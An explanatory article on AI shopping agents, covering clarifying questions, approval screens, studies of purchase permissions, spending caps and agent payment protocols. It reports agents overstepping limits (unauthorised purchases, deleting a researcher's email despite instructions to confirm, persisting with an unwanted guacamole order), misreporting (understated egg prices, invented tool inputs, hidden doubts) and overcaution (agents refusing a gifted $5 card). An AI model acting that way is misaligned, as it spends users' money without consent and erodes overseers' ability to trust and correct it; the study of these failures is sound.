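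The extra scoring also seems to have distracted some models from shopping. GPT-5.1 completed 24.5% of the tasks with the simplest single score and 13.6% with separate scores, though GLM-4.7 improved from 11.2% to 19.0%. Matsnev found that agents sometimes spent most of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and hardly any on what to do next. He concludes that developers should train models to separate the two kinds of doubt, since instructions alone don't reliably get them to do so.

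His score can't replace 1 − p in the rule. A score of 0.5 means that the request leaves something open, not that the agent has a 50% chance of buying the wrong thing. "Get me a duck for the bath" probably deserves 0.5, because most people have some view about the price. If the rule used that score, the agent would have to ask before buying a $6 toy. The score identifies doubt that the shopper could resolve, but the agent still has to consider what a mistake would cost.

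Training does seem to help. *CLEAT* (2026) reports on an agent that learned when to clarify. Given a mix of vague and complete instructions, the agent asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague ones, and it correctly judged whether clarification was needed for 83.95% of all instructions. Some other methods asked about as often but judged much less accurately, so a high rate of questions is weak evidence that an agent asks at the right moments.

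### Why a confidently mistaken agent does not ask

The agent applies the rule using its own estimate of p, so an overconfident estimate can stop it from asking. Suppose an agent is 99.99% sure that the shopper wants 500 live ducklings. It calculates an expected loss of 0.0001 × $2,000, or $0.20, and places the order because a question would cost more. If agents this sure are right only 97% of the time, the average loss is $60. Lowering the cost of a question to $0.25 wouldn't change the decision, and neither would wording the question better, because the agent still wouldn't ask it.

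Models tend to overestimate their own abilities. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded at 22% of their tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 short programming tasks it would solve, though most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. Neither study involved shopping, and both measured models' confidence that they could do a task rather than their confidence that they understood what someone meant.

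Overconfidence of this size would do little harm on an expensive order. If a question costs $0.50, an agent that estimates a 77% chance of being right will ask whenever a mistake would cost more than $2.17. With the correct estimate of 22%, it would ask above $0.64. Either way, it would ask about the ducklings. Near certainty is more dangerous. An American model that assigns almost zero probability to "pants" meaning underwear would not ask at any realistic price.

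Two findings from Kaddour and colleagues may help. Agents' estimates before starting a task tended to separate success from failure better than their estimates afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the agents had to look for bugs in the work. A purchasing agent could similarly list the ways its order might be wrong before paying. If it had to explain how an order for "500 ducklings" could be wrong, it would probably consider that the user might want bath toys.

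Some agents notice that a request is ambiguous and still don't ask. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", whose answer depends on the film. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions without that instruction, they nearly always answered. The models that asked for clarification most often, from the Claude family, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

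The models asked even fewer clarifying questions when given relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages seem to have shown them that the question had an answer, but not which answer the user wanted. Search results could affect a purchasing agent in the same way, since they list many products but contain no information about the shopper. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for answers that people rate as helpful, and so teaches them to hide their doubts. The models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar findings in its review of earlier work. In one test, ten models asked too few questions, and the problem grew worse as conversations went on. In another, agents that lacked information needed to use a tool tended to invent it.

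### Limiting the number of questions

An agent that does ask can ask too much. The most detailed study of this problem is by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, a different team from the one that tested users with limited patience. They point out that counting questions treats a useful one and a pointless one alike. Their measure, which they call user-attention cost, adds up the following for every question in a conversation:

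1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10).

Each clarifying question carries a penalty of 1 unit for interrupting the shopper. A language model acting as judge then scores how easy the question is to read (r, from 0 to 20) and how valuable the answer is likely to be (v, from 0 to 10), and lower scores add to the penalty. A question that scores 16 for readability and 8 for value has a penalty of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.4 units. A question is valuable only if the agent needs the answer, the conversation doesn't already contain it, no tool can find it, and the user can supply it. If the shopper has already mentioned the bath, "Do you mean a toy duck?" is easy to read but has little value. With scores of 18 and 2, its penalty would be 1.9 units.

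Two annotators broadly agreed with the attention cost measure. They compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, and when they expressed a preference, they found the one with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value score. Question length hardly predicted how tiring a conversation seemed. However, the annotators were reading transcripts, and someone answering questions during a working day might feel differently.

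The study tested eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6, on four kinds of customer service, one of them shopping. The shopping test used 160 WebShop tasks with requests such as "Find me milks & creams." A simulated shopper knew the dietary requirements, package size and price limit but revealed them only if the agent asked. Requests left out an average of 7.1 requirements. Agents could ask any number of questions, no more than one, two or three, or none, depending on the test condition. Confirmations that a shop's policy required did not count as questions.

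Across the four settings, the budgets cut demands on users' attention by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the score that agents earned with unlimited questions. The 86–94% range makes the budgets look better than they are, because agents that asked nothing already earned much of that score. The table therefore shows what share of the improvement from asking questions each budget kept.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved, all four settings | Improvement kept, all four settings | Attention cost saved, shopping | Improvement kept, shopping |
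|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% | 33% | 93% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% | 5% | 101% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% | −10% | 96% |

In shopping, one question provided nearly all the benefit. Agents with no limit asked only 1.28 questions on average, so a limit could remove few questions. A limit of three made the conversations more demanding, since telling models they could ask three questions seems to have encouraged some to ask more. Agents also often put several questions into the same message, so what counted as one question could be two or more.

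The larger problem in the shopping test was that agents learned too little. They discovered only 31.1% of the withheld requirements when they could ask unlimited questions, compared with 25.8% when they could ask one. A question limit protects shoppers from being pestered, but most of these agents didn't pester them. A limit also doesn't ensure that the questions are useful, since an agent could stay within it by asking about the colour and never about the maximum price.

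Some models also asked much better questions than others. Per unit of user attention, GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 improved their scores by more than twice as much as any other model. In the telecom setting, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Under one assumption about how much users value their attention, the three models that asked the best questions did best with two or three, and the other five did best with one. So models that ask better questions should be allowed to ask more of them. Telling agents to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

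Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also tested a version of the value-of-information rule. When they added it to three GPT models with the same budgets, the questions became less valuable and the agents earned 4.6 fewer points for the same demand on the user's attention. The models' own estimates of a question's value had no correlation with the judge's. This is only limited evidence against the rule, because their version measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty but not how bad a mistake would be. It does show, though, that a sound formula can't make up for poor estimates. Dong and colleagues' tests mostly offered a short list of possibilities, such as 15 diseases or three flights, which makes estimating easier than it is in open-ended shopping.

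Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, but M R and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 76 people. They trained a small model by taking detailed descriptions of images, hiding some of the details and rewriting the rest as ordinary requests. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description, and it earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered. In the study, people tried to reproduce a reference image with either the trained model or the original one. With the trained model, they got closer to the image, answered fewer questions and finished sooner. So an agent can sometimes learn more from fewer questions. Shoppers, however, have no reference image to consult when an agent asks what a product should look like.

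### Checking a question before sending it

A budget limits how many questions the agent asks but doesn't help it choose them. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues added a second step, which they call memory-guided review. When the agent drafts a question, a separate call to the same model checks it against a memory. The memory holds a word-for-word record of the shopper's request and replies, which the model can't rewrite, and a summary of the task with links to the supporting evidence. This check can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the agent already has the answer or could look it up.

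The memory stores what the shopper said separately from what the agent found. If a shop has a larger size in stock, that doesn't mean the shopper wants it.

With the same budgets, review reduced the attention that questions required by another 13% and lowered the average score by less than one point. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had rated 4 or lower and 5% of those rated 8 or higher. Without the memory, review made results worse for the same amount of attention, because it removed good and bad questions alike. An agent can't tell that a question is redundant if it can no longer see the earlier answer, as happened with earlier orders at the café in Stockholm. Review adds about eight seconds per conversation.

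In the shopping test, however, the reviewer made the mistake the memory was meant to prevent. When a page listed several waist sizes, it judged that the agent didn't need to ask for the shopper's. Nearly 95% of the questions it blocked were about requirements the shopper was withholding. More than a quarter of the sessions ended without any question, compared with 11% when the agent had a budget but no review.

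The researchers then changed the rule for shopping. To block a question, the reviewer had to cite an earlier answer, name a tool that would return the answer itself, or explain why no answer would change what the agent did, which is the test for a worthless question. On three GPT models, the new rule raised the average shopping score from 40.0 to 45.2, mostly by restoring questions that the old rule had blocked. But the agents still did no better than agents with a plain budget and the same attention cost.

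### Stating an assumption or choosing a safe default

An unsure agent can also state its assumption and carry on. It might write, "I'm ordering one yellow rubber duck, since you mentioned the bath." The shopper only has to reply if the assumption is wrong.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how often agents do this. They tested three agents that search for sources and write long reports, so their results concern research tasks and not purchases. They removed details from research questions, such as the time period or the technical terms, and recorded whether each agent asked the user for clarification, assumed an interpretation and said so, or proceeded as though unaware that anything was missing.

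When Wen and colleagues removed every important detail from the questions in their largest test, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 18.1% of the time, stated an assumption 7.6% of the time, and did not acknowledge that anything was missing in the remaining 74.3%. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in about 1% of cases or fewer and did not acknowledge the missing details in 87.2% and 92.8%, respectively. DR Tulu's public version can't hold a conversation, so its training probably did little to encourage asking.

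In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that didn't notice the gap. This doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm, because, as Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may have noticed mainly the serious gaps and overlooked those that were easy to fill correctly. But the results do show that stating an assumption doesn't make it more accurate. In one case, Wen and colleagues replaced the name of a species with "a fungus". DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of fungus, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

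When an agent is making a purchase, stating an assumption helps only if the shopper reads it in time to object. Someone who receives the wrong research report can read the assumption at the top and start again, but a shopper who reads "I assumed you wanted live ducks" after the crate has left the farm is too late to stop the shipment. If the agent states the assumption and waits before paying, the shopper can still object. If it waits for a yes, it is in effect asking the shopper to approve a chosen item.

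An agent can also reduce L instead of increasing p. A safe default is a purchase that costs little to undo, such as a cheap duck that the seller will take back. The next table compares the options using invented figures. The agent is 97% sure, and a question costs $0.50 and resolves the ambiguity. A stated assumption costs $0.10 to read, and four times out of five the shopper catches a wrong one in time, at no further cost. Returning the wrong item costs $3 in time and postage for the small order and $50 for the large one.

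| What the agent does | Expected cost if a mistake loses $8 | Expected cost if a mistake loses $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without comment | $0.24 | $60.00 |
| States its assumption, then buys | $0.15 | $12.10 |
| Buys something returnable | $0.09 | $1.50 |
| Asks first | $0.50 | $0.50 |

Asking is the most expensive option for the small order, and buying the returnable duck is the cheapest. For the large order, asking is the cheapest option. It costs far less than stating an assumption, because one shopper in five misses the message and the loss is so large. These rankings depend on the figures. If the returnable duck cost $1 more than the others, for example, the agent would do better to buy the ordinary one without comment, because being able to return the duck saves only $0.15 on average.

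Safe defaults are most useful when the shopper can't answer the question. Saracay and colleagues cite earlier research showing that whether a system should clarify first or act first depends on the user. A shopper who can't say whether they want a duck with a weighted base can put a $6 duck in the bath and see whether it tips over. Buying the duck costs more than asking a question, but it gives a far more reliable answer.

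Some requests have no safe default. Few sellers will take back 500 live ducklings, and a refund for a duck that is too big doesn't help if the grandchild it was meant for has gone home on Saturday. An agent with a deadline should therefore count the missed occasion as part of L, even when the seller offers free returns. While it waits for an answer, it can still do work that it can undo, such as comparing sellers or putting the duck in the cart.

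## When an agent may buy without approval

An agent can know exactly which product a shopper wants and still not have permission to buy it. The shopper may be waiting for payday or, if the product is a gift for a child, may want to check with the parents first. Asking a clarifying question to find out what the shopper wants therefore doesn't replace an approval step, which establishes whether the agent may pay for it.

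In a journalist's 2025 test of OpenAI's Operator, described in AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*, the agent asked whether another brand of plant-based hot dogs would do. Once the groceries were ready to order, it waited for permission to pay. The journalist never gave permission, so Operator bought nothing, although it had already established what the journalist wanted.

An approval step also lets the shopper catch mistakes that the agent didn't notice. An overconfident agent might order 500 live ducklings without asking, but if every purchase needs approval, the shopper can reject the order before it is placed. The table shows how three wrong orders might look on an approval screen.

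| Mistake | Item | Quantity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of duck | Live ducklings, lot of 10 | 1 | $45 |
| Wrong size of lot | Rubber bath ducks, carton | 1 | $500 |
| Wrong number | Rubber bath duck | 500 | $3,000 |

The screen needs to show the item, the quantity and the total, and the shopper needs to read all three. A shopper who checked only the quantity would approve both the ducklings and the carton, and one who checked only the item would approve the 500 separate rubber ducks.

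Approval is little help if the approval screen omits an important detail, such as a delivery date after Saturday, or gets one wrong. Operator understated the cost of Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, so a screen based on its report would have misled him. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human oversight works only if people can see independently what the agent is doing. For a purchase, this means the screen should show details taken from the seller's checkout, not from the agent's summary.

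### How much people would let an agent do

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) argue in *Preference Is Not Permission* that a good match with a shopper's preferences doesn't by itself justify buying. In their example, an agent knows that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes, and it finds a discounted sneaker with a wide toe. They measured how far people would let an agent go and compared this with what models did.

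In Shimizu and colleagues' test, an agent can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout or complete the purchase. It can also look for more information, ask the shopper a question or stop. To compare models with people, the researchers grouped these actions into three levels: don't buy, confirm first and buy automatically. Putting something in the cart counted as buying automatically, but 97% of the decisions at that level in the main test went as far as the checkout or the purchase.

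They varied four factors that might affect permission, apart from how well the product suits the shopper.

| Factor | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Product evidence | The information resolves the shopper's main concern | Reviews disagree, or there is no information |
| Reversibility | Returnable within 30 days | Final sale |
| Relative price | Well within the shopper's limit | Close to the limit, or suspiciously cheap |
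| Urgency | In stock | Low stock, likely to sell out |

The 270 cases drew on real Amazon and Booking.com reviews. Ten fashion profiles and five hotel profiles each had one case in which everything favoured the purchase, plus 17 variations. Fifteen annotators imagined that each profile was their own and chose the most they would let an agent do without checking with them. One annotator labelled all 270 cases and the others labelled 60 each, for a total of 1,110 labels.

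Even when everything favoured the purchase, annotators allowed the agent to buy automatically in only 26 of 63 labels. They required confirmation in 33 and refused the purchase in four. Annotators allowed automatic purchases in half of all hotel labels and a quarter of all fashion labels.

People also disagreed a great deal about when an agent should ask before buying. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about final-sale items, which nearly everyone wanted to confirm first, and least about suspiciously cheap products and products that didn't suit the shopper's taste. A company therefore can't find one setting that suits everybody.

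### Where the models went too far

Shimizu and colleagues gave the cases to sixteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. They varied the shopper's standing instruction in five steps, from "if there is any doubt, ask me before purchasing" to "don't bother checking with me".

When evidence about the shopper's main concern was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought the product with the most cautious wording, but bought it about 40% of the time with the most permissive wording. With the permissive wording, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models still almost never bought, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini almost always did. In 60% of these purchases, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting, so misreading doesn't explain most of them.

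The wording had an even larger effect on final-sale fashion items. Models held back from buying in 92% of these cases under the most cautious instruction and 17% under the most permissive. In the main test, models bought 89% of the products described as a poor match for the shopper's taste, although annotators allowed this in only 29% of their labels.

An explicit price limit worked much better. Under the more permissive instructions, price had little effect on whether models bought as long as it was below the shopper's limit. When the price was 20% above the limit, they bought only 0.4% of the time. An agent that would spend $9 of a $10 limit on a duck would therefore probably not buy it for $12.

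In a separate comparison, models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where an annotator had withheld permission. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, and Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B did worst. These rates depend heavily on a prompt that discouraged asking. In the prompt, the shopper didn't want interruptions unless they were truly necessary, and stopping at a recommendation counted as leaving the task unfinished. The annotators' labels did not change with the models' instructions, so some of the purchases counted as overreach may have been the models following the prompt.

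When everything favoured the purchase, the cautious wording brought the models closer to the annotators. The models bought 34% of the time, and 41% of the annotators' labels allowed the purchase. Across all the cases, though, the models refused more often than the annotators would have.

Shimizu and colleagues also tried having a second, cheaper model check the evidence before each purchase. If the evidence didn't resolve the shopper's concern, the agent had to ask for confirmation. This stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive wording, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 if the agent had asked about every purchase. However, the evidence was easy to judge because the researchers had written it to be either clearly sufficient or clearly insufficient, and product pages in a real shop are rarely so clear.

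### Agents with $5 to spend

Agents may refuse to spend money even when they have explicit permission. In the tongue-in-cheek paper *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a real prepaid card holding $5. They described it as a gift and told each agent to spend it on anything it liked.

Seven agents refused and one stalled. The other three chose donations to charity, which nobody had suggested:

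- Codex, running GPT-5.3, proposed the Wikimedia Foundation. After the researchers approved, it asked them to make the payment themselves.
- ChatGPT's browser agent, with access to a security researcher's stored profile, chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. It filled in the form and asked before clicking the final button.
- The same browser agent without the profile gave the money to Doctors Without Borders.

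Cesarano and colleagues count an agent's donation to the Electronic Frontier Foundation as autonomous, but the agent asked for approval before paying, even though it could infer which charity would suit the account's owner.

The refusals don't show that agents are generally careful with money. An unexpected message containing a stranger's card number looks like fraud, and one model classified it as a scam in its visible reasoning. Another agent had a rule against entering card numbers even with the user's permission. Most configurations had only one trial. The results are compatible with the overreach Shimizu and colleagues measured, because the models in that study only had to name an action and never handled a card.

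### Predicting one person's limit

If people disagree about what an agent may buy, the agent could learn each person's limit from examples. Shimizu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each annotator's labels, using the four factors and how well the product suited the shopper's taste. With 30–40 of a person's own labels, the model predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases. Its median accuracy was 0.79, and accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 0.61 to 0.93.

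The 0.79 is partly due to the task being easy. Always guessing an annotator's most common answer was right 68% of the time on average. In the same comparison, the best single combination of model and instruction was right 72% of the time. A limit learned from the annotator's own labels did better, at 82%, but would still misjudge about one case in five.

A limit learned for one kind of purchase may be useless for another. A shopper who lets an agent book any refundable hotel may still want to approve every clothing purchase. For the annotator who labelled every case, a model trained on fashion or hotels chose the right one of the three levels 83–91% of the time in the domain it was trained on. In the other domain, it did so only 31–32% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

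Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's limit into short written rules and gave them to the sixteen models. Unauthorised purchases fell by an average of 35 percentage points, but the models also missed more of the purchases that the annotator would have allowed (36%, up from 15%). The researchers derived the rules from the same cases they used for the test, so they would probably work less well on new purchases.

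The annotators were playing a role and had no money at stake. They came from the researchers' own network, and two of them, who supplied 30% of the labels, also wrote the paper, though excluding their labels didn't change the main conclusions. No annotator labelled the same case twice, so some of the differences between annotators may come from individuals being inconsistent.

The labels would also be awkward to collect, because few shoppers would judge 40 imaginary purchases before buying a duck. Their ordinary approvals can't fully replace those labels. Someone who approves a $6 duck may still have wanted the chance to check, so the agent would also have to ask whether it could skip the approval next time.

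### Rules that shoppers write themselves

A shopper could instead state the limits directly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the person had asked for, and two of those were purchases.

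Some participants approved or refused every action. Others saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for those who relied on the model's flags. The difference between writing rules and relying on flags was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

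Participants postponed most decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 31 of 35 rules about money. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 133 times out of 199. The next table shows how often they approved the two unrequested purchases when asked.

| Purchase | Judged every action | Model flagged actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
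| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules approved more. Only those who had chosen "ask" saw these requests, so the groups aren't fully comparable. Some participants may have wanted the lounge pass, particularly since no real money was involved. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't call for it, whether or not the person liked the idea.

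The results nevertheless show that requiring an agent to ask first does not firmly limit what it buys, and that seeking approval can lead to more purchases. A shopper who only wanted a duck might also approve a bath mat and a set of towels if the agent offers them. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is a poor sign that shoppers are protected.

### When consumer agents ask before paying

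Users must approve every purchase made through OpenAI's wallet, which OpenAI offers for Dots, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Constantin reports that each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that the wallet became available to US Plus subscribers on 2 December.

Other tasks have looser rules. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent can do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 after the user buys it. The agent can notice the lower price and check the store's policy on its own, but it requests the refund only after the user approves.

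OpenAI's earlier agents were also supposed to ask for approval. According to AARP, the company said in 2025 that ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, would ask for permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the now discontinued product, says that the agent paused for clarification or confirmation "when needed". An agent that decides when to pause can decide wrongly, as Operator did with Fowler's eggs. Yan mentions a similar failure in which an agent began deleting a safety researcher's email even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

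This mistake is less likely with the wallet because the card network issues the payment token only after the user approves. But Dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. If a shop's website has the user's card on file, a purchase there might bypass the wallet, so another safeguard would be needed to prevent the mistake.

OpenAI and Meta ask the shopper about each purchase, but with Amazon's "Buy for Me", which the company was testing in 2025, the shopper decides earlier. The shopper picks a product from another retailer and taps a button, and Amazon's AI then handles the payment and the order. Because the shopper has already chosen the product, there is little room for confusion over what to buy.

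### Approving every purchase

Requiring approval for every purchase protects shoppers from mistakes an agent makes confidently, but only as long as they read what they approve. The usual objection is that frequent prompts make people careless.

There is little direct evidence from shopping that repeated approval requests make people careless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes human review becoming more useful up to a point and then less useful as the reviewer tires, but the reviewer was simulated and the 125 actions came from coding. In Yan's study, the people who received the most prompts blocked the most overreach. However, they made only 18 decisions, at about eight seconds each, so the study is weak evidence about someone who has been approving groceries for a year. Matt Smith's 72 eggs may be an example of careless approval, but he might have missed them on his first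 order too.

Even a small loss of attention could matter. In an invented example, a shopper makes 200 purchases a year through an agent that is wrong 3% of the time. A mistake costs $8 on any of the 190 small purchases and $2,000 on any of the ten large ones. Reading an approval screen takes $0.10 worth of the shopper's time.

| What needs approval | Mistakes the shopper catches on the screen | Expected yearly cost |
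|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | $646 |
| Every purchase, read carefully | 80% | $149 |
| Every purchase, barely read | 30% | $472 |
| Only the ten large purchases, read carefully | 80% | $167 |

Nearly all the benefit of approval comes from carefully reading the ten screens for large purchases. Requiring approval for every purchase costs slightly less than requiring it only for those ten if the shopper stays equally careful, but it costs more if the extra 190 prompts reduce the share of mistakes caught from 80% to below about 77%.

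Software can apply a rule based on the total price even when the agent has misunderstood the request. An agent that wrongly orders 500 ducklings would still have to pay $2,000, which would trigger the approval step. A price threshold is less effective against repeated small orders. Turan notes that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one is safe. With a threshold of $50, an agent could order ten ducklings for $45 every week without asking for approval.

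### Standing permission for routine orders

Routine reorders are the best candidates for buying without approval. A shopper who has bought the same soap every month for a year already knows whether they like it, what it costs and how long it lasts. If the agent buys the wrong soap, it is also cheap to replace.

People seem to want help with routine shopping but to keep the final decision. Shimizu and colleagues cite a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Neither the survey figures nor the annotators' labels specifically cover reorders of a familiar product, for which people might well be more permissive.

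A standing permission needs to be narrow to be safe. "Keep us stocked with bath toys" leaves nearly as much open as the original duck request. A safer permission would be "Reorder this rubber duck from this seller, one at a time, at most once a month, for up to $7 including postage." If the seller starts shipping ducks in cartons of 12, or the price rises to $9, the agent needs the shopper's approval again.

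Few shoppers would write a rule like this from scratch, but an agent could propose one after several identical approvals. Yan suggests that systems look for such patterns and ask the user to confirm a narrower rule. For actions users can undo, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which they can cancel the purchase. This would suit a returnable item better than live birds, since a shopper who is asleep will miss the countdown.

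Even a narrow permission can outlast the need for it. The grandchild may outgrow rubber ducks while the agent continues to order one each month, as the rule allows. An expiry date would limit the waste, as would requiring new approval after every few orders. A monthly limit also requires an accurate record of past purchases. An agent that loses track of last week's order, as the café agent in Stockholm apparently did, can exceed the limit without detecting the error.

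## Spending caps and limits enforced outside the model

A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, per purchase or per period. Software outside the model enforces it, unlike a limit that the shopper writes in the request. An agent that loses its record of past orders can't keep to a monthly limit, but a wallet or card company that tracks the spending can still stop it.

A written limit such as "under $10" affects what the agent tries to buy. Models usually respect such limits, as they did in Shimizu and colleagues' test, but they have to read the limit, remember it and compare it with the right price, with or without postage. An agent may also disobey a clear instruction, as one reporter's agent did when it kept trying to buy guacamole.

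If an agent repeatedly attempts a $2,000 purchase, a lower spending cap will block it every time, because the software only compares the amount with the cap. For the same reason, the software can't detect that a $45 order is for the wrong kind of duck.

### A $50 cap on the duck order

Suppose again that the agent is looking for the lowest price per duck among the original three listings. If a payment fails, it tries the next-best listing.

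| Cap per purchase | What the agent buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 live ducklings | $2,000 |
| $50 | Ten live ducklings | $45 |
| $10 | One rubber duck | $6 |
| $5 | Nothing | $0 |

The $50 cap saves the shopper $1,955, but the agent still orders ten live ducklings. At $4.50 each, they are cheaper than the rubber duck, so the agent picks them once the cap rules out the crate of 500. The cap limits the loss but doesn't correct the agent's misreading of the request. Even the $10 cap gets the right duck only by luck, because the agent would buy a single live duckling instead if a seller offered one for $5.

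A cap on each purchase does not limit the number of purchases either. Forty-five lots of ten ducklings at $45 per lot would cost $2,025, slightly more than the crate that the cap blocked. An agent could place all these orders without bad intent if it forgot its earlier ones.

The shopper therefore needs a cap per period as well. If an agent makes n purchases in a period, with a cap of c on each and a cap of B on the total, the most it can spend is the smaller of

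n × c and B.

With c at $50 and B at $100 a month, twenty purchases can cost at most $100 instead of $1,000.

A $100 monthly cap has weaknesses too. If it resets on the first, the agent can spend $100 on the 31st and another $100 the next day. A cap that covers any 30 consecutive days would prevent this, but the agent could still waste about $1,200 in a year. Mistakes also use up money the shopper needs for other things. After two orders of ducklings at $45 each, only $10 remains for the month's groceries.

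Finding one cap that suits every purchase is hard. A cap high enough for an agent to replace a $900 washing machine is 150 times the price of a $6 rubber duck. A separate cap for each task, such as $10 for the duck, protects the shopper much better, but someone has to set it each time, and often the agent does.

### Limits on more than the price

Software can also enforce limits on things other than money. Each limit stops some wrong orders, misses others and blocks a few that the shopper would have wanted.

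| Limit | Wrong order it stops | Wrong order it misses | Good order it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount: up to $10 | Either lot of ducklings | A $6 duck that tips over | A $12 duck that floats upright |
| Quantity: one | 500 separate rubber ducks | One crate of 500 ducklings | Two ducks for twins |
| Category: toys | Any live duckling | A $500 carton of rubber ducks | A rubber duck listed under bathroom accessories |
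| Seller: one toy shop | Ducklings from a hatchery | 500 rubber ducks from the toy shop | The same duck at a lower price elsewhere |
| Time: payment by Thursday | A purchase after the grandchild's visit | A duck that ships too late for Saturday | A duck that comes back into stock on Friday |
| Returnability: refundable items only | Live birds with no refund | A returnable duck in the wrong size | A duck with the grandchild's name on it |

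The quantity limit usually counts listings, so it doesn't block the crate, which is sold as a single listing. Combining a spending limit with a category limit would restrict the agent to cheap toys, so the worst likely outcome would be a $6 duck that disappoints the user.

Adding every available limit would block too many good purchases. If each of the six limits wrongly blocked 5% of good purchases, independently of the others, together they would block 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A shopper whose agent fails that often will probably loosen the limits or stop using them.

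### What the payment protocols can enforce

A payment system can enforce a limit only if it receives the limit in a form it can check. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced for this purpose in September 2025, records limits in mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a shopper has authorised an agent to buy. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the money. Either can be "open", setting limits for a future purchase, or "closed", authorising one particular purchase.

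Open mandates can limit which items the agent buys, how many, how often, from which sellers and with which cards. They can also limit the payment amount and date, and set a total budget for repeated purchases. AP2 can therefore encode most of the standing permission to buy a $7 rubber duck every month. If the mandate allowed at most 12 orders at $7 each, the agent could spend no more than $84.

The limit on items requires the cart to contain exactly the listed products in the listed quantities. Applied to a grocery list, this limit would have blocked the 72 eggs that Matt Smith's agent added to his order.

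AP2 has no standard limit for category or returnability. Developers can define new limits, but a company whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed. A shopper who insisted on returnable goods could therefore buy only from merchants that had adopted that limit. The total budget counts only purchases under the same mandate, so ten mandates with budgets of $100 each allow $1,000 in spending.

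OpenAI and Stripe introduced a different system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in 2025. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token that works once, for one merchant and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The limits listed in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* include no field for the item, quantity or category.

OpenAI's description of the token uses the checkout total as its example of a maximum amount, so the cap depends on what is in the cart. If the agent has put $2,000 worth of ducklings in the cart, the token allows $2,000. This prevents a merchant from overcharging and a thief from using the token elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent the agent from ordering too much. The shopper has to catch that by checking the cart and rejecting it.

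Stripe has its own version of the token, which also lets the agent set the currency, maximum amount and expiry. A preview of Stripe's programming library adds an interval after which the maximum amount resets, so a cap could apply to each period.

A wallet can add some of the missing checks. *Agentic checkout*, the documentation for one such project, describes a wallet that fetches the cart's contents from the merchant instead of relying on the agent's account. It then checks each item's category and price, the seller, and the total. This protects against the agent's mistakes, but it still relies on the merchant to categorize items correctly, for example by labeling ducklings as animals.

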